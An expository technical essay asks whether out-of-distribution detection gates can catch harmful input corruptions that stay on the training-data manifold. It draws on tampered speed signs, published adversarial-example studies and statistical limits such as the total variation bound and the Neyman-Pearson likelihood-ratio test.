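# Can Out-of-Distribution Detectors Catch Corruptions That Lie on the Training Data Manifold?

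## Corrupted inputs, detection gates and the data manifold

Out-of-distribution detection methods check whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Engineers want this check because a model can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. A detection gate uses such a method to score each input, then accepts or rejects it before the rest of the system uses the model's output. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call this kind of component a runtime monitor and have in mind systems such as driverless cars, surgical robots and landing drones.

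The approach assumes that dangerous inputs look strange, but an altered road sign can look normal. The Northern Advocate reported that a resident north of Kerikeri, New Zealand, used professionally made reflective numbers to change the 100 km/h signs on her road to 80. A car camera that reads such a sign perfectly will report 80 even though the legal limit is still 100, and a photograph of the sign may contain nothing that reveals the change.

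*Much ado about 92* (Yates, 2010) reports on a clumsier fake, a 92 km/h sign pasted over a 60 sign in the Australian state of Victoria. A police sergeant pointed out that no 92 km/h limit exists there, so a list of legal limits is enough to catch it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body, wants carmakers to use roughly this filter. According to FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, its road tests found cars displaying limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which exists in the UK, and its engineer asked for systems to discard such readings. The filter would stop the 92 in Victoria but would miss the 80 in Kerikeri, which is a legal limit.

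Here, a corruption is any change to an input, accidental or deliberate, that comes after the true signal. For a speed sign, the true signal is the limit that the road authority set. A corruption is harmful when it makes the model's output wrong, whether or not anyone intended it. An anonymous complaint, National Highways' *Damage to sign speed limit* (2025), describes a car under adaptive cruise control that braked because it misread a damaged 50 mph sign as 30. In 2020, the security firm McAfee showed that a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make the cameras of two 2016 Teslas read it as 85. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape. A newer camera did not make the mistake, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited.

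These cases illustrate the problem but don't show that it is common on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks aimed to hide signs from the camera rather than change what it reads. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and worked every time in the other two.

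### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A list of legal limits gives only a yes or no. Most gates instead compute an out-of-distribution score, a number that expresses how unlike the training data an input is. The designer builds the score without examples of corruption. The gate rejects an input x when its score s(x) is greater than a threshold t.

Two rates describe how such a gate performs. The catch rate is the share of corrupted inputs it rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Suppose a gate examines 1,000 clean signs and 50 corrupted ones, and rejects 20 of the clean and 30 of the corrupted. Its catch rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

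Even a 2% false positive rate can be high when few inputs are corrupt. If 100 signs in a million are corrupt, the same gate catches 60 of them and stops about 20,000 clean ones, so about 99.7% of its alarms are false.

To summarize a detector's performance in one number that doesn't depend on the threshold, researchers often plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random corrupted input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many whose false alarm rates no operator would tolerate, a detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor catch rate at the threshold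 an operator would use.

Papers differ on whether a "positive" is an input the gate accepts or one it rejects, so readers should check before interpreting a false positive rate. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, count accepted inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of attacks that get through.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition leaves the boundary vague for any single image. When they brightened photographs step by step, a classifier at one brightness level had lost about 13% of its accuracy but still got more than 80% of the images right. The definition doesn't settle whether the photographs at that level are out-of-distribution.

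The altered 80 sign is ambiguous in another way. Its origin is foreign to the training data, since no road authority made it, but it looks like the signs in that data. A gate that receives just the image can score only the sign's appearance.

### The manifold hypothesis

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Very few points in that space are photographs, and choosing the numbers at random produces static. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold in that space. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close enough, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, which is two for the Earth's surface.

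For example, one widely used dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, but the scene varied in only three ways, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. Moving the lamp shifts the picture along the manifold and gives another good picture of the face. Changing scattered pixels shifts it off the manifold, because no lamp or camera position would produce the resulting speckled image.

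For ordinary photographs nobody knows the number of coordinates in advance, and researchers estimate it from the distances between images. In a set of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a small radius r of a point grows like r to the power d. Doubling the radius multiplies the neighbours by 4 on a surface and by about a thousand in ten dimensions. Write r_1, r_2 and so on up to r_k for the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, closest first. A standard estimate of the dimension around that image, D, is the inverse of an average of logarithms:

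$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, combined such estimates over whole datasets by averaging their inverses. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with 150,528 numbers per image, they got between 26 and 43, depending on k. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they got between 7 and 13. They also tested the method on artificial images from a generator with at most ten free inputs. The estimates settled around ten, which is some evidence that the method works on images.

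The exact estimates of intrinsic dimension are less reliable than the gap between them and the pixel count. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators. On the sculpted face, whose dimension most researchers take to be 3, the estimates range from 3.49 to 25.71. On images of the handwritten digit 1, they range from 7.92 to 84.66, all far below the 784 pixels in each image.

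The shape of the manifold is also in doubt. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) estimates the dimension separately for each class of image, finds that it varies between classes, and concludes that images fit a collection of separate manifolds better than a single one. Pope and colleagues themselves call the manifold hypothesis controversial. Even if it holds for some data, it may not hold for others. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) notes that it cannot hold when the variables are independent of one another. Photographs lie near a low-dimensional set in pixel space because their pixels depend so heavily on their neighbours.

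The manifold's thinness matters for a detection gate, whether the manifold has one piece or many. If a small change to an ImageNet picture has a random direction, on average only 43/150,528, or about 0.03%, of its squared length falls along a flat 43-dimensional piece of a 150,528-dimensional space. Random noise therefore points almost entirely away from the manifold. To stay on it, a change has to follow the structure of the data, as moving the lamp or swapping one well-made numeral for another does.

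### A two-direction example

A toy data set isolates the geometry. Each clean point is a pair (u, v), whose coordinates are independent and have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for u but only 0.1 for v, so the points form a long, thin cloud around the horizontal axis. That axis, the line v = 0, represents the data manifold, so u measures position along the manifold and v measures displacement from it.

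A corruption that moves the point (0.3, 0.05) a distance of 0.5 could take it along u to (0.8, 0.05) or along v to (0.3, 0.55). The move along u is only half a standard deviation of the clean data in that direction, so the corrupted point still lies among the data. This is an on-manifold corruption. The move along v is five standard deviations and takes the point away from the data, which makes it an off-manifold corruption.

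A point can lie on the manifold and still be unusual. The point (8, 0) is exactly on the axis but eight standard deviations from the centre, where clean data almost never occur. Malinin and Gales make the same distinction for photographs. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, other collections of natural photographs are out-of-distribution even though they lie on the manifold of natural images. Corruptions are hard for a gate to detect when they move an input to a well-populated part of the manifold.

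### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is, but the operator of a system wants to know whether the model is wrong on it. Much writing on detection conflates the two, although models can be right or wrong on both usual and unusual inputs.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | An untouched 100 km/h sign, read as 100 | The altered Kerikeri sign, read as 80 where the limit is 100 |
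| **Unusual input** | A speed sign with stickers in random places, which McAfee's classifier still read correctly | A stop sign with specially designed stickers, which a classifier in McAfee's tests took for an "Added Lane" sign |

A gate that works exactly as intended accepts the untouched road sign and rejects the misread stop sign. However, it also rejects the randomly stickered sign, which discards a good answer, and it lets the Kerikeri sign through.

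Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting out-of-distribution inputs catches a network's errors. They used two neural networks and 27 test sets containing new kinds of object, degraded images or adversarial attacks, and simulated a perfect detector by giving it the correct label, in or out of distribution, for every image. In most of the experiments, this detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors. It did best on new kinds of object, but even there the median share of errors missed was above 7%.

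The detector rejected every altered image by construction, so all the errors it missed were mistakes on unaltered test images. The experiment is good evidence that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is different from detecting errors, even when the detector is perfect. But it counted every corruption as out-of-distribution, so it doesn't measure how well detectors catch corruptions that resemble the training data.

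Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's prediction and also gets past the detector, because an attacker gains nothing from a strange input that the detector rejects or an ordinary-looking one that the model gets right.

### Four things that could limit a gate

How often can a gate reject harmful corruptions that look like training data, at a false alarm rate its operator can accept? Malinin and Gales argued that no model can be wholly free of on-manifold attacks, so the question applies beyond road signs. A low catch rate could have any of four causes, which require different remedies.

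The distributions of clean and corrupted inputs may overlap. If they are identical, no score computed from the image can separate clean inputs from corrupted ones. The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and is defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

Alternatively, the distributions may differ in a way that takes too much computation to find. A gate in a car has only a fraction of a second to run, and some patterns could be too hard to find even with far more computation.

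Designers may also have too little training data, since they have only a finite sample of the clean distribution. They might have no trouble if they knew it exactly. Pope and colleagues cite a result from learning theory that the number of samples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension, regardless of the number of pixels. By that result, a 43-dimensional manifold would take far more samples to learn than a 7-dimensional one.

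Finally, the gate may receive too little information. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* explains that most new cars compare the camera's reading of a sign with the limit stored in a digital map. This comparison can flag an ordinary-looking 80 sign where the map lists 100, because the check doesn't rely on the image alone. Maps also introduce errors. When a council lawfully lowers a limit, the new sign causes the same mismatch until someone updates the map. In Thatcham's tests, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, a Tesla Model Y struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

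## Whether harmful corruptions can lie on the data manifold

A gate with a good enough map of the data manifold could catch every corruption that moves an input off it, but some harmful corruptions stay on it. The Kerikeri sign is an easy example, because someone replaced one legal limit with another. Most research addresses the narrower question of whether a small change can make a classifier wrong while keeping the image on the manifold and its correct label the same. The answer depends partly on what "on the manifold" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least four senses.

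### Four senses of "on the manifold"

In the loosest sense, an input is on the manifold if it is in the support of the data, meaning that clean data have some chance, however small, of falling within any given distance of it. This rules nothing out in the two-direction example, because the support of the normal distributions is the whole plane. It rules out more when the data have hard limits. For example, if the corner pixels in a set of handwritten digits are always black, an image with a grey corner is outside the support.

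A stricter sense of "on the manifold" requires high density, meaning that clean data are common around the input. Moving the point (0.3, 0.05) along u to (0.8, 0.05) lowers the density by about a quarter, while moving it the same distance along v to (0.3, 0.55) lowers the density by a factor of about three million. But the density at (8, 0), which is on the manifold, is about 20 million times lower than at (0.3, 0.55), which is off it. A gate with a density threshold could therefore accept the off-manifold point and reject the one on the manifold.

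Nobody can write down the support or density of the distribution of photographs, so researchers instead use a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. An input is on the learned manifold if the model can produce it. Membership therefore depends on the model as well as the input, since a poor model may be unable to reproduce some genuine photographs and may produce images that no camera would.

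Finally, some researchers call an input "on the manifold" if people can't tell it from an unaltered one. Whether people can tell depends on whether they have the original to compare it with. If someone edits the collar off a pullover in a photograph, viewers can easily see the change next to the original but can't see it otherwise. A gate normally has no original to compare the input with.

An image can be on the manifold in one sense but not in another. If a corruption replaces a genuine handwritten 5 with a genuine handwritten 6, the result is on the manifold in every sense, provided the generative model is good enough. An image midway between the two is a harder case. Averaging the pixels gives two faint, overlapping digits, which nobody would write. A generative model trained on all the digits together can make a smoother midpoint, a single shape with features of both. That shape is on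 the learned manifold by construction, even though few people write anything like it.

| Corrupted input | In the support | High density | On a learned manifold | Looks unaltered on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine 6 in place of a genuine 5 | Yes | Usually | Nearly, if the model is good | Yes |
| A generated shape midway between a 5 and a 6 | Perhaps | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| A 5 with faint noise in its blank corners | No | No | No | Often |

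The swapped digit raises a separate problem, which is whether it counts as an error at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, require in addition that the original label still be the most probable one for the altered image. In symbols, an image x with label y becomes an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ when the classifier f gets it wrong but the true distribution p still favours y:

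$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

By this definition, the genuine 6 is not an adversarial example, because "6" is now the correct label. The midpoint is one only if it is still more likely to be a 5. The broader definition of a harmful corruption includes the swapped digit, because it compares the output with the true signal, which was a 5. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples in the sense that Stutz and his co-authors use, but it would still report the swapped 6 as a 6, so this error needs a different remedy.

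### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but others stay on it

To test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make 1.12 million small images. A known formula produces each image from its letter, font and transformation settings, so the manifold is the set of all images the formula can produce.

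They also used handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and photographs of celebrities, for which no such formula exists. For these images, they trained a separate generative model, called a VAE-GAN, for each class. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder network turns a code back into an image. A third network learns to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, while the decoder learns to make that harder.

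The researchers then ran a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 4,377 adversarial letters, they searched the transformation settings for the nearest picture on the manifold. This was almost always the original letter, so the distance back to the manifold was about the size of the change, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on 3,837 adversarial digits with a cruder method, which treats the manifold near an image as a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

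Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier makes few mistakes along the manifold, so its training loss hardly changes there. An attack that follows the steepest increase in the loss therefore heads away from the manifold. This tendency could help a gate, but the researchers note that their measurement can't be used as a detector because it requires both the original image and the altered one.

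They also found adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the latent code or the transformation settings, rather than the pixels, and decoding the result. The successful changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they appeared in every dataset. The letters are the best evidence because their manifold has an exact formula, so a faulty generative model can't explain the result.

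Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new data from the same distribution as the training data. To check, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five classifiers for each training set size. Classifiers trained on more images had lower test error, and on-manifold attacks against them succeeded less often. The relationship was clear for letters and digits and weaker for clothes, where the generated examples resembled real mistakes less closely. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely depended on test error, and against one type of network it stayed near 100% for all training set sizes.

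If they are right, the best defence against this kind of corruption is a more accurate classifier, and an out-of-distribution detector is the wrong tool. But test error is a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is to attack, because it measures how often the classifier is wrong on random inputs, and an attacker can choose the input.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

A classifier can have an error rate too small to measure and still have errors near almost every input. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. All points on a sphere are equally likely, which removes most of the ambiguity about the manifold. An attack that keeps a point's distance from the centre fixed leaves the point in the support, with the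 same density and correct label.

The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors while staying on the sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

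This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. On the inner sphere in n dimensions, the heights of points above the equator have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n is 500. A polar cap containing just 1% of the surface therefore reaches down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is about that far from the cap.

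A cap is also the best case. Of all the regions with a given share of the surface, it is the one that keeps the greatest average distance from the other points. Write μ(E) for the share of the sphere that a model gets wrong and d(E) for the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. The bound is then approximately

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so errors lie within about 0.10 on average. At an error rate of one in ten million the figure is 5.2 standard deviations, or about 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance. The bound holds for any classifier, and when the researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, all came close to it.

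Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example". That seems right for an out-of-distribution score, since every point on a sphere is as ordinary as every other. But a different gate could catch every error by measuring a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with the network's answer. It would work because it is a better classifier than the network, not because it detects unusual inputs.

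The bound doesn't make errors inevitable either, because it applies only to a model that makes some. A simpler network whose design suited the problem learned to separate the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points. When the researchers trained it on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gets close to perfection with a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so the method can use the distances between points to tell which sphere they are on.

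Networks can be this accurate without learning the rule because they can ignore much of the input. Gilmer estimates that a classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still misclassify only one in 100 trillion points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attacks on such classifiers. The attacks change the coordinates that the classifier uses and adjust the ignored ones to compensate, so a point on the outer sphere stays exactly on that sphere while the classifier's answer changes.

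Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the bound weakens when data vary more in some directions than in others. In the two-direction example, a model that is wrong on 1% of points could have all its errors at u greater than 2.33 or all of them at v greater than 0.233. The average distance to an error is ten times greater in the first case.

Gilmer and colleagues found the same effect in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. A network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples reached about 5.0 with an error rate of 1.4%, although the true distance is probably somewhat smaller. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robust classifiers than the ordinary one. *From Approximation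 to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats bounds of this type as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### A boundary that hugs the data

Another explanation puts the nearest errors just off the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, imagine natural images as a thin horizontal sheet in a box. They propose that a classifier's boundary between cats and dogs runs almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, dipping below the cats and rising above the dogs in shallow dimples, rather than cutting vertically through the sheet. An attack then only has to move a cat image a short way down, through the bottom of its dimple, not the long distance along the sheet to the nearest dog.

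In their account, training produces this shape in two stages. The boundary first moves quickly towards the sheet, because most corrections push it that way, and then bends slowly around individual examples. They observed both stages in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell in the first few rounds of training and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence, since the distance was already small at the start.

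Their more useful experiment compared attacks on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They then projected each step of an attack to run either along the learned manifold or at right angles to it. The table gives the distance each restricted attack needed as a multiple of the distance an unrestricted attack needed. It also gives the share of the unrestricted attack's squared length that ran along the manifold, which follows from the ratios they report.

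| Dataset | Share of an ordinary attack along the manifold | Share for random noise | Distance needed by an attack along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 times as far |

The last column supports the dimpled picture. Attacks at right angles to the manifold had to go only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones, while attacks along it had to go roughly four to six times as far. The shares are less convincing because, although unrestricted attacks run almost perpendicular to the manifold, so does random noise. The attacks were closer to perpendicular than random noise only on CIFAR-10.

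This is compatible with the results on the spheres. Errors can exist along the manifold even when closer ones lie just off it. An attacker who makes the smallest change that causes an error will then leave the manifold and give a gate something to detect, so avoiding the gate requires a larger change. On the small pictures, those larger changes also made the images look like the intended class. An attack along the manifold that turned a plane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings, so it is unclear at what point the picture stops showing a plane.

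### Whether "on-manifold" attacks are on the manifold

In these experiments, every attack except those on the letters and spheres stayed on a learned manifold, which only approximates the true one. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this. Even on the letters, where they tried a VAE-GAN alongside the exact formula, the VAE-GAN produced an irregular "A" that is, strictly speaking, off the true manifold. Most of their on-manifold celebrity faces were not very realistic.

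The approximation in the dimpled-manifold experiments is even rougher. The ImageNet autoencoder used codes of 3,584 numbers, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the whole dataset at no more than 43. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the directions that counted as on-manifold lead off the real manifold. The autoencoder also reconstructed photographs poorly, so the attack started at a point outside the autoencoder's manifold and moved parallel to it. On average, a reconstruction was 38.8 away from the original photograph, while the on-manifold attack moved the photograph by only 0.85.

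A model that covers several classes can also fail by turning an image of one class into an image of another. When Stutz and colleagues replaced their separate class models with a single model for all classes, some attacks produced images that truly belonged to a different class, even after they cut the permitted change in the code from 0.3 to 0.1. Those images may well be on the manifold, but the classifier is right to assign them to the new class.

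Both problems affect tabular data, where nobody can check the result by eye. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained encoders and decoders on six datasets, including census records, credit applications and features of phishing websites. They altered the codes the encoders produced to change a classifier's prediction. They counted an altered row as an outlier if its code was too far from the codes of the training data, adjusting for how much those codes vary in each direction. These are their results against a plain neural network, compared with a standard attack that changes the row directly.

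| Dataset | Direct attack: success | Direct attack: outliers | Attack on the code: success | Attack on the code: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

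On phishing websites, the attack on the code avoided most of the alarms without any loss in success rate. On census records it also avoided most of them, but its success rate fell by almost half. It failed on the credit data, which has only 1,000 rows, too few to train a good encoder and decoder. On electricity prices and pen-drawn digits, the direct attack produced fewer outliers than the attack designed to avoid them, so a change made without regard for the manifold can still pass this kind of test.

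These outlier rates probably understate how often the attack on the code produces outliers. He and colleagues judged each row with the same encoder whose codes they had altered, so the test can't detect anything that the encoder fails to represent. Their printed formula also compares a distance with a threshold meant for squared distances. For a code of 16 numbers, that puts the cutoff at about 26 instead of about 5. If their program does the same, a row could be far outside the training data and still pass.

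The success rates also do not separate the classifier's errors from rows whose correct answer has changed. The researchers used one model for all classes, and in the earlier experiments this let images cross class borders. If an attack raises the education and working hours in a census record and the classifier then predicts a high income, that prediction may be correct for the altered record.

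## The limit that binds every detector

However a detection gate works, it rejects some set R of the possible inputs. Write P for the distribution of clean inputs and Q for the distribution of corrupted ones. The false alarm rate is then P(R), and the catch rate is Q(R). Falling in R is one event, and the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability for any event, so

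$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate} = Q(R) - P(R) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

If the total variation distance is 0.2, for example, a gate with a false alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 25% of corrupted inputs.

The argument holds however the gate chooses R. It covers a density model, an ensemble of networks and a probe that reads a network's internal activations, because all of them compute their decision from the input. A gate that decides partly at random can't beat the bound either, since its two rates are averages over deterministic gates.

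### The best possible gate

To reach the bound, a gate should reject exactly those inputs that are more probable under Q than under P. Such a gate often has more false alarms than an operator can accept. The best gate for a lower false alarm rate ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio,

$$L(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where p and q are the densities of the clean and corrupted distributions. It rejects an input when L(x) exceeds a cutoff c, which the designer sets to give the desired false alarm rate. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no gate with the same false alarm rate, or a lower one, has a higher catch rate.

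Suppose a rival gate has a false alarm rate no higher than the likelihood-ratio gate's. Inputs that only the likelihood-ratio gate rejects have ratios above c, so accepting them lowers the rival's catch rate by more than c times the reduction in its false alarm rate. Inputs that only the rival rejects have ratios of c or less, so rejecting them raises its catch rate by at most c times the increase in its false alarm rate. That increase can't exceed the reduction, so the rival's catch rate can't be higher.

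In the two-direction example, suppose that a corruption adds 0.5 to u and that the designer knows this. Corrupted values of u then have mean 0.5 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is exp(0.5u − 0.125), which rises with u, so the best gate rejects large values of u. A cutoff of 1.645 gives a 5% false alarm rate. A corrupted value exceeds that cutoff when it is more than 1.145 standard deviations above its own mean, which happens 12.6% of the time.

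If the corruption instead adds 0.5 to v, each point moves five standard deviations. The cutoff is then v = 0.1645, and only about four in 10,000 corrupted points fall below it. Two normal distributions with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

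| | Shift of 0.5 along u | Shift of 0.5 along v |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.197 | 0.988 |
| Catch rate at 5% false alarms | 12.6% | 99.96% |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.9998 |
| Share of alarms that are real if 1 input in 100 is corrupted | 2.5% | 17% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the bound allows a detector to catch at most 24.7% of points shifted along u, about twice what the best gate catches. The gate reaches the bound only with a cutoff of u = 0.25, where it catches 59.9% of corrupted points but also rejects 40.1% of clean ones.

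The last row of the table shows that the first gate would be of little use in practice. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them corrupted, it catches about 13 corrupted inputs and stops 495 clean ones. The second gate catches practically all 100 but also stops 495 clean inputs, so an operator facing rare corruptions would want a stricter cutoff even there. A stricter cutoff loses few catches for the shift along v, but most of the few there are for the shift along u.

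The shift along u is much easier to detect if many inputs share it. The average of u over 100 clean inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a common shift of 0.5 moves the average by five standard deviations. A gate that rejects batches with a high average catches 99.96% of shifted batches while rejecting 5% of clean ones. The bound still holds, because each observation is now a batch of 100 inputs, and the total variation distance between clean and shifted batches is at least 0.988. Practical batch tests use the same principle, but a gate that must clear each input before the system acts on it may not be able to wait for the other 99.

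### Overlap sets the bound

Now suppose the model's task is to say whether u is positive, and a corruption reverses the sign of u. A model that is perfect on clean points gets every corrupted point wrong. But the clean cloud is symmetric, so reversing the sign leaves its distribution unchanged. The total variation distance between the clean and corrupted distributions is therefore zero, and a gate that rejects 5% of clean points also rejects exactly 5% of corrupted ones.

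The same is true of any corruption that maps the data distribution onto itself. Knowing both distributions exactly doesn't help, and neither does unlimited computing power. This limit therefore differs from cases where two distributions differ but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Testing inputs in batches doesn't help either if the inputs are independent, because 100 reversed points have the same joint distribution as 100 clean ones. Swapping every 80 sign with a 100 sign would come close to this case in a district where the two were equally common and stood on similar roads. A gate that also checked a digital map could do better.

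At the other extreme, a camera could freeze and send the same real, unaltered photograph over and over. Every input is then on the manifold in all four senses. But a working camera almost never produces exactly that photograph again, so the total variation distance is close to 1. A gate that rejects exact copies of the photograph catches every corrupted input with almost no false alarms, but the designer can build it only if they know the pattern. The photograph gets the same out-of-distribution score each time, so if that score is ordinary, a gate that relies on it accepts every copy.

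A corruption that halves u is a less extreme case. It moves every point towards the centre of the cloud, where clean data are most common, and the total variation distance is 0.32. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best gate rejects values of u close to zero and catches 10% of corrupted points. A gate that instead rejects the most extreme 5% of clean values of u catches only about 0.01%, because the corrupted points look more typical than the clean ones. Rejecting inputs at random would catch 5%.

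The bound therefore doesn't depend directly on whether corrupted inputs lie on the manifold. There is an indirect effect, because corruptions that move inputs off the manifold usually produce inputs that rarely or never appear in clean data. On the manifold, the clean and corrupted distributions can overlap completely, partly, or not at all.

### Corruptions that nobody has specified

The designer of an out-of-distribution score doesn't know q, the density of corrupted inputs, which the likelihood-ratio gate requires. In the two-direction example, the designer could instead reject the 5% of clean points with the lowest density, whatever direction they lie in. This gate catches only 6.9% of corrupted points shifted along u, compared with 12.6% for the gate designed for that direction. It still catches more than 99% of those shifted along v.

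Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for every score, there are corrupted distributions against which it does no better than chance. They treat detection as a statistical test of whether a single input came from the training distribution P or from any other distribution. For any score, even one that uses perfect knowledge of P, they construct a different distribution Q that the score can't distinguish from P.

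The construction works because a score reduces an entire image to one number, so many different images share the same score. It makes some of the images with a given score less probable and the others more probable to compensate. Repeating this over a range of scores produces a distribution that differs from P but has the same distribution of scores. At every threshold, the gate rejects the same share of images from both distributions, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof assumes only that, over some range of scores that occurs with positive probability, images with the same score are not all identical.

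One example in the paper uses a round normal distribution in two dimensions, with its density as the score. The density depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so the score cannot detect any corruption that preserves this distance. One such corruption flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which leaves all the points in two of the four quadrants. Another moves every point onto a diagonal line.

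The total variation bound shows how much the score misses. In the first case, half of the clean points lie in quadrants that the corruption empties, so the total variation distance is 0.5. A gate designed for the flip could catch 10% of corrupted points at 5% false alarms, twice as many as the density score. In the second case, clean points almost never fall exactly on the diagonal, so the total variation distance is 1 and a gate that rejected the diagonal would catch every corrupted point.

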